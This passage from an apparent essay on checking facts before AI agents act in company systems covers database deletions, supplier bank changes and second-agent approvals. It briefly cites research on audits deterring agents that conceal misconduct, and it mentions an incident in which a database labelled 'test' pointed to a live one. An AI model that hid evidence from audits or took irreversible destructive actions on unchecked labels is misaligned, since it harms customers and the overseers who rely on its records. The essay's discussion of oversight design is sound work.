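In the CRM, the best source for many important facts is the customer. Before deleting a customer's data, an agent could ask for confirmation at an address the customer used before the deletion request arrived. The signed contract is better evidence of an agreed discount than three call summaries, which may all come from one call.

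The outside source for deployment metadata is often the running system. Before deleting a database labelled "test", an agent could run a read-only query to check whether customers have used it recently. It should send the query to the same address the deletion command will use. In the July 2026 incident, the stored address of the "test" database pointed to the live one, so a query to the real test database would have found nothing wrong. If the query is inconclusive, the agent should ask the team responsible. It should find that team in the staff directory instead of in a label that another agent may have written.

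A second agent's approval meets the strictest requirement only if that agent obtained its own evidence. The company should also keep the evidence where neither agent can edit it. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) use a mathematical model to show that rare audits can deter every type of agent from misconduct only if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it.

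### Cost and delay

One objection to these checks is that they take too long. Companies use agents partly to avoid phone calls, and a supplier that takes a week to answer will be paid late. Employees under pressure may also record calls they never made.

But few records need an outside confirmation. On the earlier assumptions about bank changes and the price of a call, a company with 1,000 suppliers would spend about €400 a year confirming every reported change. Typing errors and attempted frauds would add some calls, but the total would still be small compared with one lost payment of €18,400. These figures exclude routine calls to suppliers that haven't reported a change.

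Adding more models is a poor substitute for calling the supplier, even if it costs less. In Kohli's panel, going from five models to nine added only about 0.2 effective votes. A company that can afford only one extra check on a bank account should contact the supplier.

Delay is harder to address, because some suppliers reply slowly and some decisions can't wait. In those cases, an agent may be able to choose an action that the company can reverse. If a database labelled "test" is slowing down other systems and nobody can confirm the label, the agent could take it offline without deleting anything. If the database turns out to be live, customers lose service until somebody restarts it, but the company still has its data.
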